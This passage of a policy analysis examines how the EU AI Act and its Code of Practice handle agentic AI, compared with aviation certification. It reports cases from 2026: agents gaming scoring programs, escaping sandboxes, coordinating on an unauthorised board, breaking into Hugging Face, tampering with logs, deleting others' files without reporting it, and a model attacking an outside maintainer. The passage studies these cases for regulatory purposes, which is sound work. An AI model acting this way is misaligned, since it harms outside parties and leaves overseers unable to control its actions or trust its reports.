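Independent certification is worth copying, since the AI Act lets the providers of most high-risk systems assess themselves. But the MAX shows that an outside authority needs enough expertise to judge a manufacturer's work independently. JATR thought the FAA may have had too few specialists on the project because of a staff shortage, and some of the engineers overseeing Boeing had limited experience with key technical aspects of the aircraft. If the EU's AI Office, with its 36 model evaluators, had to approve every advanced model before release, it would probably delegate most of the work to the developers too.

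The case for copying accident investigation is stronger. Under an international convention, countries investigate serious accidents to prevent the next one, without assigning blame or liability. KNKT had the flight recorders, Boeing's safety analyses and the help of American investigators, and it published a report criticising Boeing, the FAA, the airline and the workshop that had repaired the sensor. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system investigates a serious incident itself after reporting it. An agency with KNKT's access could have collected evidence about the office agent's split payment from all four companies involved. It would also need reports of near misses. The flight the night before the Lion Air crash counted as a serious incident that KNKT should have investigated, but the captain's report left out the stall warning and the use of the cut-off switches, so the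 airline treated the problem as a routine fault.

Aviation certification also requires more evidence as a system gains more power to do harm. Boeing made the system more dangerous when it raised the limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and should have analysed it accordingly. The AI Act's heavier duties don't change when an office agent gets a company credit card. Requiring a new risk assessment for any large increase in an agent's permissions would fix this. The FAA hasn't fully applied this principle itself, since the inspector general still lists as open a recommendation to update its rule on changed designs.

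The methods of proof carry over much less well, partly because an agent has no stable specification. Investigators could compare what MCAS did with what Boeing had designed it to do. The office agent's users give it only a goal, which changes with every job, and let it choose the steps. The lending agent has one job and written limits, so it is closer to the systems that aviation inspectors are used to assessing.

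There is also little comparable data on AI failures. KNKT could look up how often false stall warnings had occurred on 737s over 17 years, but AI companies have no agreed equivalent of a flight hour and no common definition of a failure. Governments could improve the data by requiring consistent reporting, though the figures for one model might be of little use in judging the next.

The last problem is that aircraft certification has no severity class for a component that works well and gets around its limits, and more reporting won't solve it. Certification analyses deal with functions that fail or operate when they shouldn't. Aviation's separate security rules for deliberate interference are meant for hackers, not for the aircraft's own parts. Suppose the lending agent's payments pass through two safeguards that each miss one bad payment in a thousand. If the safeguards fail independently,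 both will miss the same bad payment one time in a million. But an agent looking for a way through may find a kind of payment that both miss and make it every day, and then the bank can't estimate its risk by multiplying the two rates.

MCAS worked against its pilots only by repeating one movement of the stabiliser. Once the crew on the earlier flight had cut off the stabiliser's electric control, MCAS had no other way to move it. An AI agent that can write and run code might look for another way to act if it were cut off like this.

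Engineers can respond by assuming that a component will fail in the worst way and limiting what it can do. The pilots of a modified MAX don't have to trust MCAS, because they can always overpower it. A spending limit outside the lending agent works the same way, and if a small conventional program enforces it, an inspector can check every line of that program. The limit would hold as long as the agent couldn't alter the program or get to the money another way.

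## Do the EU's systemic-risk rules treat models as agents?

The EU's rules for the most capable AI models have a category for a component that works well and gets round its limits, which aircraft certification lacks. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* tells developers to consider whether a model might evade human oversight, disregard the law or seek power. A reader could take this as a concession that some AI models behave as agents, or could conclude that the EU has only applied its usual product procedure to some strange new hazards.

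### How the model rules entered the Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before the public had generative AI tools. Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU's Political Agreement on the AI Act* notes that the draft had no specific requirements for such tools. The Commission had sorted AI mainly by use, so the draft rules applied to a language model only if someone built it into a system with a regulated use.

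The Council, which represents the member states' governments, made the first change in the position it adopted on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Digital Policy Alert, a database of policy changes, records that the position added a new title for AI systems that can be used for many different purposes. According to a later Council document, the new Article 4b covered general-purpose systems "which may be used in high-risk AI systems", and the Commission could adjust the requirements for them. So the Council was still concerned with where general-purpose systems might be used.

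In 2023 the European Parliament proposed a different rule, Article 28b, with requirements for foundation models themselves. Developers can adapt these models to many uses.

The two institutions then had to agree on one text with the Commission, and a dispute over foundation models nearly prevented it. France, Germany and Italy pressed for codes of conduct instead of binding rules. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) warned in November that the dispute could endanger the whole Act, and described a Commission compromise that kept different tiers of duties but weakened them overall. The last round of talks began on 6 December 2023. Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, reported that negotiators settled the model rules within the first 22 hours and that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed. They agreed on the rest of the Act by 9 December.

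The deal created the systemic-risk tier, which uses a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations as a proxy for capability. The experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that the heavier duties would apply to 5 to 15 companies. In July 2025, in a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years and asked the Commission to update it.

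*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an article on the December deal, examines whether the model rules depart from the original risk-based proposal. They do in one respect, because the Commission based its proposal on what a system is for, whereas the new tier is based on what a model can do. The preamble and the Code added a separate consideration, what a model tends to do without being told to.

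### Recital 110

Recitals are the numbered paragraphs of an EU law's preamble. They impose no duties, but courts use them to interpret the articles. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page gives the full text of the recital that explains systemic risk. Much of the recital lists harms familiar to safety regulators, such as major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors. It also mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and the risk of models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating'".

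The recital contrasts these issues of control with "potential intentional misuse". Lawmakers therefore separated people using a model to do harm from a model failing to do what people meant, as when the office agent split a payment to get round an approval limit. The recital also lists a model's autonomy and its access to tools among the factors that affect the risk, and both matter much more for software that acts than for software that only answers questions.

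Lawmakers wrote that "international approaches" had identified the need to pay attention to such risks, rather than stating the concern as their own. The phrase about control also appears in the Bletchley Declaration, which the EU and more than two dozen countries signed at an AI safety summit in Britain in November 2023, five weeks before the deal on the Act. The recital still describes systemic risk in terms of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects", which is the language of product law.

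### What the Code of Practice lists

The Code, published in July 2025, is much more detailed and divides the possible sources of systemic risk into three groups. Capabilities are what a model can do, including long-term planning, evading human oversight and knowing "if it is being evaluated". Propensities are "inclinations or tendencies of a model to exhibit some behaviours or patterns". The third group covers affordances and context, such as which tools the model can access and how many people use it.

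The office agent shows why capabilities and propensities need different tests. A tester could confirm that the agent was able to write an email in the managing director's name by asking it to write one. But the publisher's problem was that the agent wrote such an email when nobody had asked. To find out how often that happens, a tester has to give the agent ordinary jobs and watch what it does.

Appendix 1.3.2 lists ten kinds of propensity. Some, such as discriminatory bias and unreliable performance, are familiar from other software, but lawlessness is not. The Code defines it as showing too little regard for the "legal duties that would be imposed on similarly situated persons" or for the legally protected interests of the people affected. The words "would be imposed" show that the drafters didn't think a model has legal duties. They measured its behavior against the duties of a person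 in the same position, much as Ayres and Balkin want courts to hold AI programs to standards written for people.

Suppose a company hires a security tester to break into its own network. The law forbids her to attack a stranger's computer along the way, even if that would help her do the job. A model that attacks the stranger's computer while doing the same job shows lawlessness in the Code's sense. The comparison is harder when no human job matches the model's. No clerk or salesman holds ten thousand conversations at once, and the Code doesn't explain whom to compare a model that does with.

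The appendix also lists "goal-pursuing", harmful resistance to goal modification, "power-seeking" and "colluding" with other AI models. The drafters put quotation marks around three of these terms, and around "hallucinate", but not around lawlessness, misalignment or resistance to goal modification. The marks may be a refusal to say that models really have goals or conspire, but they are weak evidence of one. The drafters also put them around "computer use", an industry term for operating a computer through its screen, which implies nothing about minds, and left them off "power-seeking behaviour" in Appendix 1.4. The definition of propensities is better evidence of what they meant, since it ties every item on the list to behaviour.

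Appendix 1.4 of the Code requires every company that signs it to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For most other risks, the company compiles a list of candidates and works out which are systemic for its model. For each of the four, it must write scenarios, run tests, model how the harm could come about and estimate the risk. It may conclude that the risk is acceptable, but only after this assessment. The possible origins of loss of control include deception, self-improvement and a model's reasoning about itself.

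### From purpose to tendency

The case for a concession rests on this shift in what companies have to examine. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses classifies the office agent by what its provider sells it for, so its tendency to get round spending limits doesn't affect its classification. Under the Code, that tendency matters however the agent is marketed. If two models have the same capabilities and instructions, but one evades approval steps ten times as often, its developer has more to explain.

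A sceptic can fairly reply that product law has always dealt with tendencies, such as brakes fading when they get hot or medicines having side effects. But brakes don't fade less during an inspection. The Code requires companies to minimise "the risk of model deception during model evaluations", such as sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability in a test. Regulators have long worried that a manufacturer might cheat on a test, as Volkswagen did, but a rule about the product itself deceiving the tester is new. It makes little sense unless the drafters thought that some models adjust their behaviour to their situation, which is a fair description of an agent in the sense of something that plans and acts.

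The concession is narrow, though, because it appears in a voluntary code. The binding definition of systemic risk, in Article 3 of the Act, refers to "high-impact capabilities" and doesn't mention propensities. A company that hasn't signed the Code must still assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it can propose another way of doing so and argue about how much weight propensities deserve.

### Foreseeable harm, listed in advance

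Faroldi (2026), of the University of Pavia, makes the fullest argument for continuity in *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation*. Faroldi thinks product-style risk assessment needs a stable purpose, a limited set of foreseeable misuses, and harms whose probability and severity someone can estimate. A coffee machine meets all three conditions, but a coding agent can combine steps in ways its developer never thought of. It can also change the odds of harm through its actions, for instance by editing a file that other programs rely on.

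Faroldi, who served on one of the Code's working groups, accepts that it lists risk sources that are "recognisably agentic". But he calls systemic risk "conceptually continuous" with ordinary product risk. In his view, lawmakers dropped the intended purpose but kept the rest of the product-safety approach. The provider still has to foresee the harms, list them in advance and do most of the safety work before release. He sees the same approach in the Code's remedies, such as cleaning the training data, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse some requests and releasing it in stages. Like Gardhouse and colleagues, he thinks these help little with an agent whose individual steps all look harmless. He adds that a filter can't prevent loss of control if the agent gets round it.

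He is right about the listing, but he overstates the rest. The Act's definition covers effects that are "actual or reasonably foreseeable", so a harm that has happened counts even if nobody predicted it. The Code requires companies to assess a model throughout its life, monitor it after release, and take account of serious incidents and near misses. They must also test whether their safety measures have been "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted", which is close to the failure he describes. The drafters also invoked the precautionary principle for risks that nobody can yet fully assess from the evidence.

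A practical worry remains, which is that a company can only test the scenarios it has imagined, even though putting loss of control on a fixed list forces every signatory to write some.

The worry also doesn't show that the rules treat models as mere products. Any organisation responsible for something it can't fully predict lists the hazards in advance, even when those hazards come from people. Banks, for example, list the ways their own staff might steal.

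Faroldi proposes two ways forward. For agents in a closed setting, he would multiply the probability of breaking each rule in a run by a weight for how much the breach matters, then add the results. Suppose the lending agent contacts an applicant's employer in 2 runs out of 1,000 and overpays in 1 run out of 1,000, and the bank considers an overpayment ten times as bad. The risk is then 0.002 × 1 + 0.001 × 10, or 0.012 per run. The bank could compare that figure with next month's, or with a rival product's. But the method needs reliable probabilities, and Faroldi thinks nobody can get them for a truly general agent.

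For general agents, he wants developers to build systems that treat legal norms as reasons to act, rather than as drawbacks to weigh against the gains. This would come much closer to treating a model as an agent than anything in the Code does. But he also argues that observers can't reliably distinguish an agent that accepts a norm from one that merely complies with it. If he is right, a regulator could not tell whether a developer had succeeded.

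Both readings of the EU's rules are valid because they concern different things. The EU has changed what a developer must look for, but the developer still carries out the assessment, judges whether the result is acceptable and is accountable if things go wrong. The rules impose no duties or penalties on models and give them no rights.

### Whether the EU did this quietly

If this is a concession, the circumstances give some support to the view that the EU made it quietly. *Byte by byte* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks corporate lobbying, calls the final negotiations "secretive" and describes how large technology companies lobbied over foundation models. The most striking language is in an appendix to a voluntary code, and the recital attributes the concern about control to other people.

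The wording of the rules was never hidden. The press covered the dispute over foundation models for weeks. The experts in charge of the Code's safety chapter spent nine months on it, and their statement on the Future of Life Institute's site describes several rounds of drafting with comments from providers, civil society and independent experts. The Commission published the final version.

Governments and companies, however, argued publicly over whether foundation models should have binding rules at all, not over whether such models behave like agents. So "quietly" is unfair if it suggests concealment, but the EU did change what safety law examines without announcing the change.

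### Measuring a tendency

A law about tendencies is only useful if someone can measure them, and several groups did so in late 2026. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, includes cheating rates for 20 models and files them under loss of control. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains the method. Gray Swan gave each model 25 scenarios and ran each variant five times. It counted a run as cheating if the agent tampered with the scoring, reached the goal in a way that defeated its purpose, or crossed a boundary it should have respected. One agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

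OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Two newer Google models fell in between, Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6%. These figures depend only on whether the file was still there, so nobody had to judge whether an agent meant to cheat.

Other researchers also define cheating by outward behaviour. In a July 2026 study, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counted a model as cheating if it went outside the scope of its task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. UK AISI used another AI model to find cases and treats its totals as minimums because that model may miss some. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on AI judges by planting detectable shortcuts in the tasks, so that a program can recognise when an agent takes one.

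Cheating isn't loss of control. The owners of the shared storage could still switch the agent off. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that a model that cheats when little is at stake may behave worse when the stakes are higher. That seems plausible, but the cheating rates don't prove it.

Even colluding can be studied without asking whether agents conspire. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see one another's work. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the record showed the cheat as accepted, 94% copied it, and most copied it even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. These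 agents were imitating one another rather than conspiring, so "colluding", the Code's word, may be too strong. The result still matters for applying the Code, because a model that rarely cheats alone could cheat often in a team.

### Replaying an incident

The most detailed study of a single tendency followed an accident in a July 2026 cybersecurity test. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a software project whose owner had no part in the test. The model had internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI reported no real-world harm.

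During the test, the model's reasoning described the project's maintainer as a simulated character. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this was an honest mistake. The researchers restarted the task just before the attack, in a simulation with no internet connection, and edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider. They let some copies continue the task and asked others direct questions about the maintainer.

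As the evidence grew, the model answered more often that an attack would hurt a real person and was out of scope. Yet with all 16 edits in place, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 samples out of 25. Most of the other models they tested showed a similar but smaller gap between answers and actions.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", in quotation marks. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and counted how often each appeared when they asked a model whether the maintainer was real, a method that doesn't depend on whether the model is conscious. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file for AI coding assistants, which plenty of human programmers also have. Every invalid argument they found favoured the conclusion that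 the maintainer was simulated, whereas ordinary confusion should also produce some mistakes in the other direction. They suspect that the model's reasoning leaned towards whatever let it finish the task, but admit that this is hard to analyse.

The same approach would work for other items in the Code. These are examples of what a tester could record:

| Tendency | What a tester could record |
| --- | --- |
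| Lawlessness | How often the model does something the law would forbid a person in the same job to do |
| Resistance to goal modification | Whether it keeps following an old instruction after its operator replaces it |
| Power-seeking | How often it acquires passwords, money or computing power that its task doesn't require |
| Colluding | Whether agents that can exchange messages help hide one another's breaches |

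Philosophers could use the table whether or not they accept Dennett's intentional stance, though those who accept it would readily say that a model with high scores wants power.

Propensities are harder to interpret than to measure. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated security tasks and measured how often each tried to attack an outsider. The rates ranged from 0% to 60%, with Mythos 5 the highest. Anthropic's later models were at or near zero, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, so the researchers can't tell whether the models had improved or had recognised the test. GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of runs, but in 89% its reasoning described its results as fabricated, so it might act differently on a real network. A regulator who wants to rely on propensities will need to know how often a model suspected a test, as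 well as how often it misbehaved.

The Act's threshold is not much help here either, because training computation is a rough guide to a model's capabilities and seems to be a worse guide to its behavior. In the security tasks, attacks became more common from GPT-5.5 to the more capable GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, but in Gray Swan's tests one of OpenAI's most capable models cheated least of all.

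The Code also doesn't set an acceptable failure rate, whereas aircraft certification sets one for catastrophic failures. Signatories write their own criteria and have to justify them. A company that found its model cheated in 8% of runs would have to decide for itself whether that was too much, and the AI Office would have no fixed limit to compare the result with.

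## Does EU law reach a model that has not been released?

Under the Code of Practice, developers should find out how often a model oversteps its limits, but only for models that the AI Act covers. EU product law normally applies only once a product is placed on the market. OpenAI never meant to release the research prototype behind much of the Hugging Face break-in, so it is unclear whether the Act applied to that model.

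### The incidents of 2026

The earliest incident involved RubyGems, a public registry for code written in the programming language Ruby. In May its maintainers stopped accepting new accounts because of what looked like an attack. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*, reports that researchers now believe OpenAI's agents were responsible. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*, the researchers say the agents flooded the registry with 2,000 packages and tried to steal API keys, which work like passwords for programs. OpenAI says the agents' tasks were benign.

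In July, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face. The best independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR states that the report notes every redaction by OpenAI that was important to its conclusions.

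About 1,200 agents were supposed to work alone, each in its own sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Instead they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. These totals come from noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary of METR's report. According to Greenblatt (2026), a summary with the same title as the report, within four hours the agents had found a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym, the test they were taking. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scoring program worked. The noze summary adds that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed, so an inspector can't simply trust the records of such an incident.

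Faisal (2026) reports in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* that Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 test runs from its own records and found that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations in three incidents. Anthropic said a misunderstanding with its testing partner had left the models connected to the internet. Google's disclosure about its Gemini model followed in September.

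Some of these models were already on sale and others were not. OpenAI says an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role" at Hugging Face (quoted in Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*). Faisal lists the three Anthropic models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal test model.

### When the duties begin

Under Article 2, the AI Act applies to companies that place AI systems on the EU market or put them into service. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for the company's own use, so the Act can cover a bank that builds a credit-scoring system only for its own branches. For general-purpose models, the article lists only placing on the market.

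Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

Yet the European Commission says in its guidelines on general-purpose models that the duties on the most capable models apply throughout a model's life. That life begins with the large pre-training run, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from huge amounts of data, and ends when the provider retires the model. The Act itself requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold for systemic risk, which may be well before training ends.

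*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), a chapter of a legal commentary, helps reconcile these rules by separating the question of how early the duties start for a model the Act covers from the question of whether the Act covers a model that stays inside the company. Similarly, a carmaker has to design safe brakes before it sells the first car, but a car that never leaves the factory may never need approval.

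A developer may not yet know whether it will release a model. Pistillo notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. If a model broke into another company's systems during a period like that, the developer's duties might depend on a release decision it hadn't made yet.

The Commission could more easily argue that the Act covers some of the 2026 models. Article 2(8) exempts testing before release, so it doesn't exempt a test of Claude Opus 4.7 that took place after Anthropic began selling the model. The guidelines also treat all versions that a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model. If OpenAI's prototype came from the same pre-training run as a model that OpenAI sells in Europe, the Commission could call the prototype an unreleased version of a model that the Act already covers. OpenAI could reply that the guidelines aren't binding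 and can't override an exemption in the Act.

### Routes to covering an internal model

The hardest case is a model that no customer will ever use and whose developer has released no related model. Suppose a developer in California lets engineers in its Dublin office use such a model through a coding agent. The agent, which combines the model with tools and permissions, is an AI system. Pistillo examines four ways to bring such a system within the Act.

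| Route | How it would apply in Dublin | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Putting a system into service | The company supplies the agent for its "own use in the Union" | It is unclear what "in the Union" requires |
| Placing a system on the market | The company uses the agent in its own business, which may count as commercial activity | Product law normally expects a company to supply someone else |
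| Using a system in the EU | The Dublin office is a deployer | Deployers have few duties unless the system is high-risk |
| Producing output that someone uses in the EU | The Dublin staff use code that the agent wrote in California | The Act's preamble refers to output *intended* for use in the EU |

The first route is the strongest, because the definition of putting into service expressly includes a provider's own use. Pistillo adds that if a company meant its staff to use the system, internal use is the system's intended purpose.

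The second route is less convincing. Pistillo argues that commercial activity can include a company's own use of a product, borrowing a definition from the EU's deforestation regulation that covers use "in the business of the operator or trader itself". But under the Commission's handbook of product law, which Pistillo also cites, placing a product on the market normally requires an offer or agreement between at least two parties.

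The fourth route fits an escaped agent poorly. An attack on a server in Paris is a kind of output that arrives in the EU, but nobody in Paris is using it in any ordinary sense, and the developer in California never intended it to go there.

Even if one of these routes works, it brings only the system under the Act. The coding agent is probably not high-risk, so the company would have few duties for it. The duties to test for loss of control and report serious incidents apply to the model, which the Act covers only once the company has placed it on the market.

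Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), an earlier summary of the argument, answers this with Recital 97 of the Act. Developers rarely use a bare model and instead build it into a system. Under Recital 97, a provider that does this and puts the system into service should be treated as having placed the model on the market. If so, putting the Dublin coding agent into service would also count as placing its model on the market.

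The best objection comes from the same recital, which says the duties on models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as these are not essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. Pistillo points out that the Commission's guidelines list use for "internal processes" among their examples of placing a model on the market. But that example refers to processes that are essential to a product or service, or that affect people's rights in the EU.

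The case for covering the model is therefore strong if it writes and checks the software behind the company's paid products, but weak if it only takes tests.

Andrš also thinks companies can't assume a model is outside the Act just because they keep it in-house. She considers the question especially important for recursive self-improvement, because it often happens within the developer's own company. The recital may support her view here, since a model that designs the company's next commercial model seems essential to providing that commercial model.

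Pistillo still calls the question open. California's Senate Bill 53 avoids this uncertainty by expressly requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

### The research and testing exemptions

Two exemptions could still put an internal model outside the Act. One of them, Article 2(6), covers systems and models that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". This exemption has no end date, so how broadly the Commission interprets it matters a great deal.

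Apollo Research reads the exemption for scientific research narrowly. It compares the wording with REACH, the EU's chemicals law, under which scientific research takes place in controlled conditions, on a laboratory scale, and without the aim of developing a product. Its examples of exempt research include a simulation of how a fruit fly walks and "model organisms", which are models deliberately given a flaw so that researchers can study it. It accepts that the Commission might instead extend the exemption to very large projects, on the scale of CERN's particle collider.

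OpenAI calls its prototype a research model, but a company that sells AI would find it hard to show that science was the only purpose, as the Act's permanent research exemption requires. The company would still have the temporary exemption in Article 2(8). According to the Act's preamble, product-oriented research is outside the Act until the company places the result on the market or puts it into service.

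Pistillo argues that the temporary exemption ends as soon as a company deploys a model, even if only its own staff use it. This reading would cover the coding agent in Dublin. It might not cover the Hugging Face break-in, because those agents were being tested and had no regular use in the company. In that case, the Commission would have to show that OpenAI was also using the prototype for ordinary work.

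*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers say the Act does not cover testing because of the exemption. Commission officials seem to disagree. Faisal says they take an "effect-based view", in which the exemption stops applying to a test once an escaping agent affects people outside the laboratory, such as Hugging Face's users in the EU.

The text gives little support to the effect-based view, although the view is attractive as policy. Under Article 2(8), the exemption ends when the model is released, and the article doesn't mention damage. Similarly, if a carmaker's prototype crashes through the fence of a test track, the company hasn't put the car on the market, although it may well have to pay for the damage under other laws.

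Article 2(8) gives the officials some support because the exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", and breaking into a working company seems to fit that phrase. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic meant its agents to leave the test. Read literally, the Act could impose duties on a company that openly tests a system on the public but none on a company whose containment fails. A court might be reluctant to accept that odd result.

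### Which incidents a company must report

Providers of models with systemic risk must "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a note by the law firm act legal, says the Commission has published a template for these reports and made clear that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argue that the Act required a report in that case but may not in future ones. The Act's definition of a serious incident shows how this could happen. An incident counts only if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

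- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Suppose an agent escapes its sandbox and copies passwords from a dozen companies, and an engineer happens to notice and switches it off before it uses any of them. In aviation this would count as a near miss, and people worried about loss of control could learn as much from it as from almost any other incident. But it may not have caused any harm on the list, although the stolen passwords could raise a data protection issue.

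The Code of Practice is somewhat stricter than the Act. Its signatories, which include OpenAI, promise to submit a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. That would cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but companies can disagree about what makes a breach serious.

The RubyGems incident has already raised the question of how far the reporting duty extends. In September, the Commission confirmed that it had received no formal report of the incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI also did not report a case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. The Hugging Face break-in appears to be the most serious of OpenAI's known incidents, so Euractiv suggests that the company may interpret the duty narrowly.

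OpenAI has a plausible defence. It has said publicly that it couldn't confirm its agents tried to exploit security flaws at RubyGems. The maintainers closed registrations, which is a nuisance and perhaps costly, but is hard to classify as any of the four harms.

The duty also requires a provider to keep track of incidents, which weakens that defence. Outside researchers published the RubyGems findings about four months after the event. If companies had to report only the incidents they noticed, those that monitored their agents least would have the least to report. The reporting duty had applied since August 2025, before the incident, although the Commission could not yet fine anyone for ignoring it.

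### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August, and it can now fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they went to providers of general-purpose models and were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about how they meet their heavier duties. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could matter a lot for internal models because staff may be the only people who know what a model has done.

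The Commission's tone hardened in September. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and that the Commission could in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public over specific incidents.

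In October the AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Constantin, who cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the Office's first requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One of the security questions was whether models run in environments they can't break out of. According to Uuk, the Commission asked both companies for more information in November, including about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

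Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission says it has only sent requests for information and is still assessing the replies.

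If the evaluation unit's 36 people each read one message a minute, they would need about four working days to read the Hugging Face agents' 70,000 messages, before checking whether any records were false. That is manageable for one incident, but the 36 people Stan counts have to evaluate models from every provider. In METR's investigation, three people learned a great deal in six days because OpenAI let them work on its premises, which suggests that access matters as much as staff numbers.

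### Recalling a model that nobody bought

The AI Act's definition of recalling an AI system includes disabling one that deployers already have. The Act doesn't define recall or withdrawal separately for models, but the meaning is clear enough when a company sells a model and runs it on its own servers. The company would switch the model off for its customers in the EU.

Recalls and sales bans have no effect on an internal model, because it has no customers or sales. If the Commission ordered the Californian developer to keep its model off the EU market, nothing would change, because the developer had no plans to release it there. The Commission might be able to stop the engineers in Dublin from using the model, but their colleagues in California could continue, and an agent that escaped there could reach a European server just as easily.

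The Commission's power to demand safety measures is more useful. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the provider to reduce that risk. It could ask a developer to run cyber tests on a network with no route to the internet, and to store logs where the agents can't edit them. These measures deal with how the Hugging Face agents got out and what they did next. But the Commission can demand them only for a model the Act covers, so the developer could raise the same objections about research and release.

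The Commission could also put pressure on a company through the models it does sell. The Commission would struggle to justify recalling a commercial model because of what an unreleased one did, unless it could show that both had the same fault. A fine would be easier to apply because it depends on the company's turnover rather than sales of a particular model, but the Commission would still have to prove a breach of the Act.

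A narrow reading of the Act also gives developers an incentive to keep dangerous models in-house. A developer that doubts whether a model is safe enough to release could avoid the duties to evaluate it and report incidents by not releasing it, and still use it to help develop the next model. This incentive is stronger for more dangerous models. Pistillo's reading would remove much of the advantage, since the duties would begin once the company's own staff in the EU started using the model for ordinary work. It would still not cover models that a company uses only outside the EU or only in tests, and covering those would probably require amending the Act.

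## Sector rules, liability and frontier-model laws in the United States and Britain

The United States has no general AI act. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic support a broad federal bill, but Congress has not passed it. Most American regulation of AI is therefore use-based, meaning the agency that oversees an activity also oversees the AI used in it. Britain chose the same approach in 2023.

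### Existing agencies and planned changes

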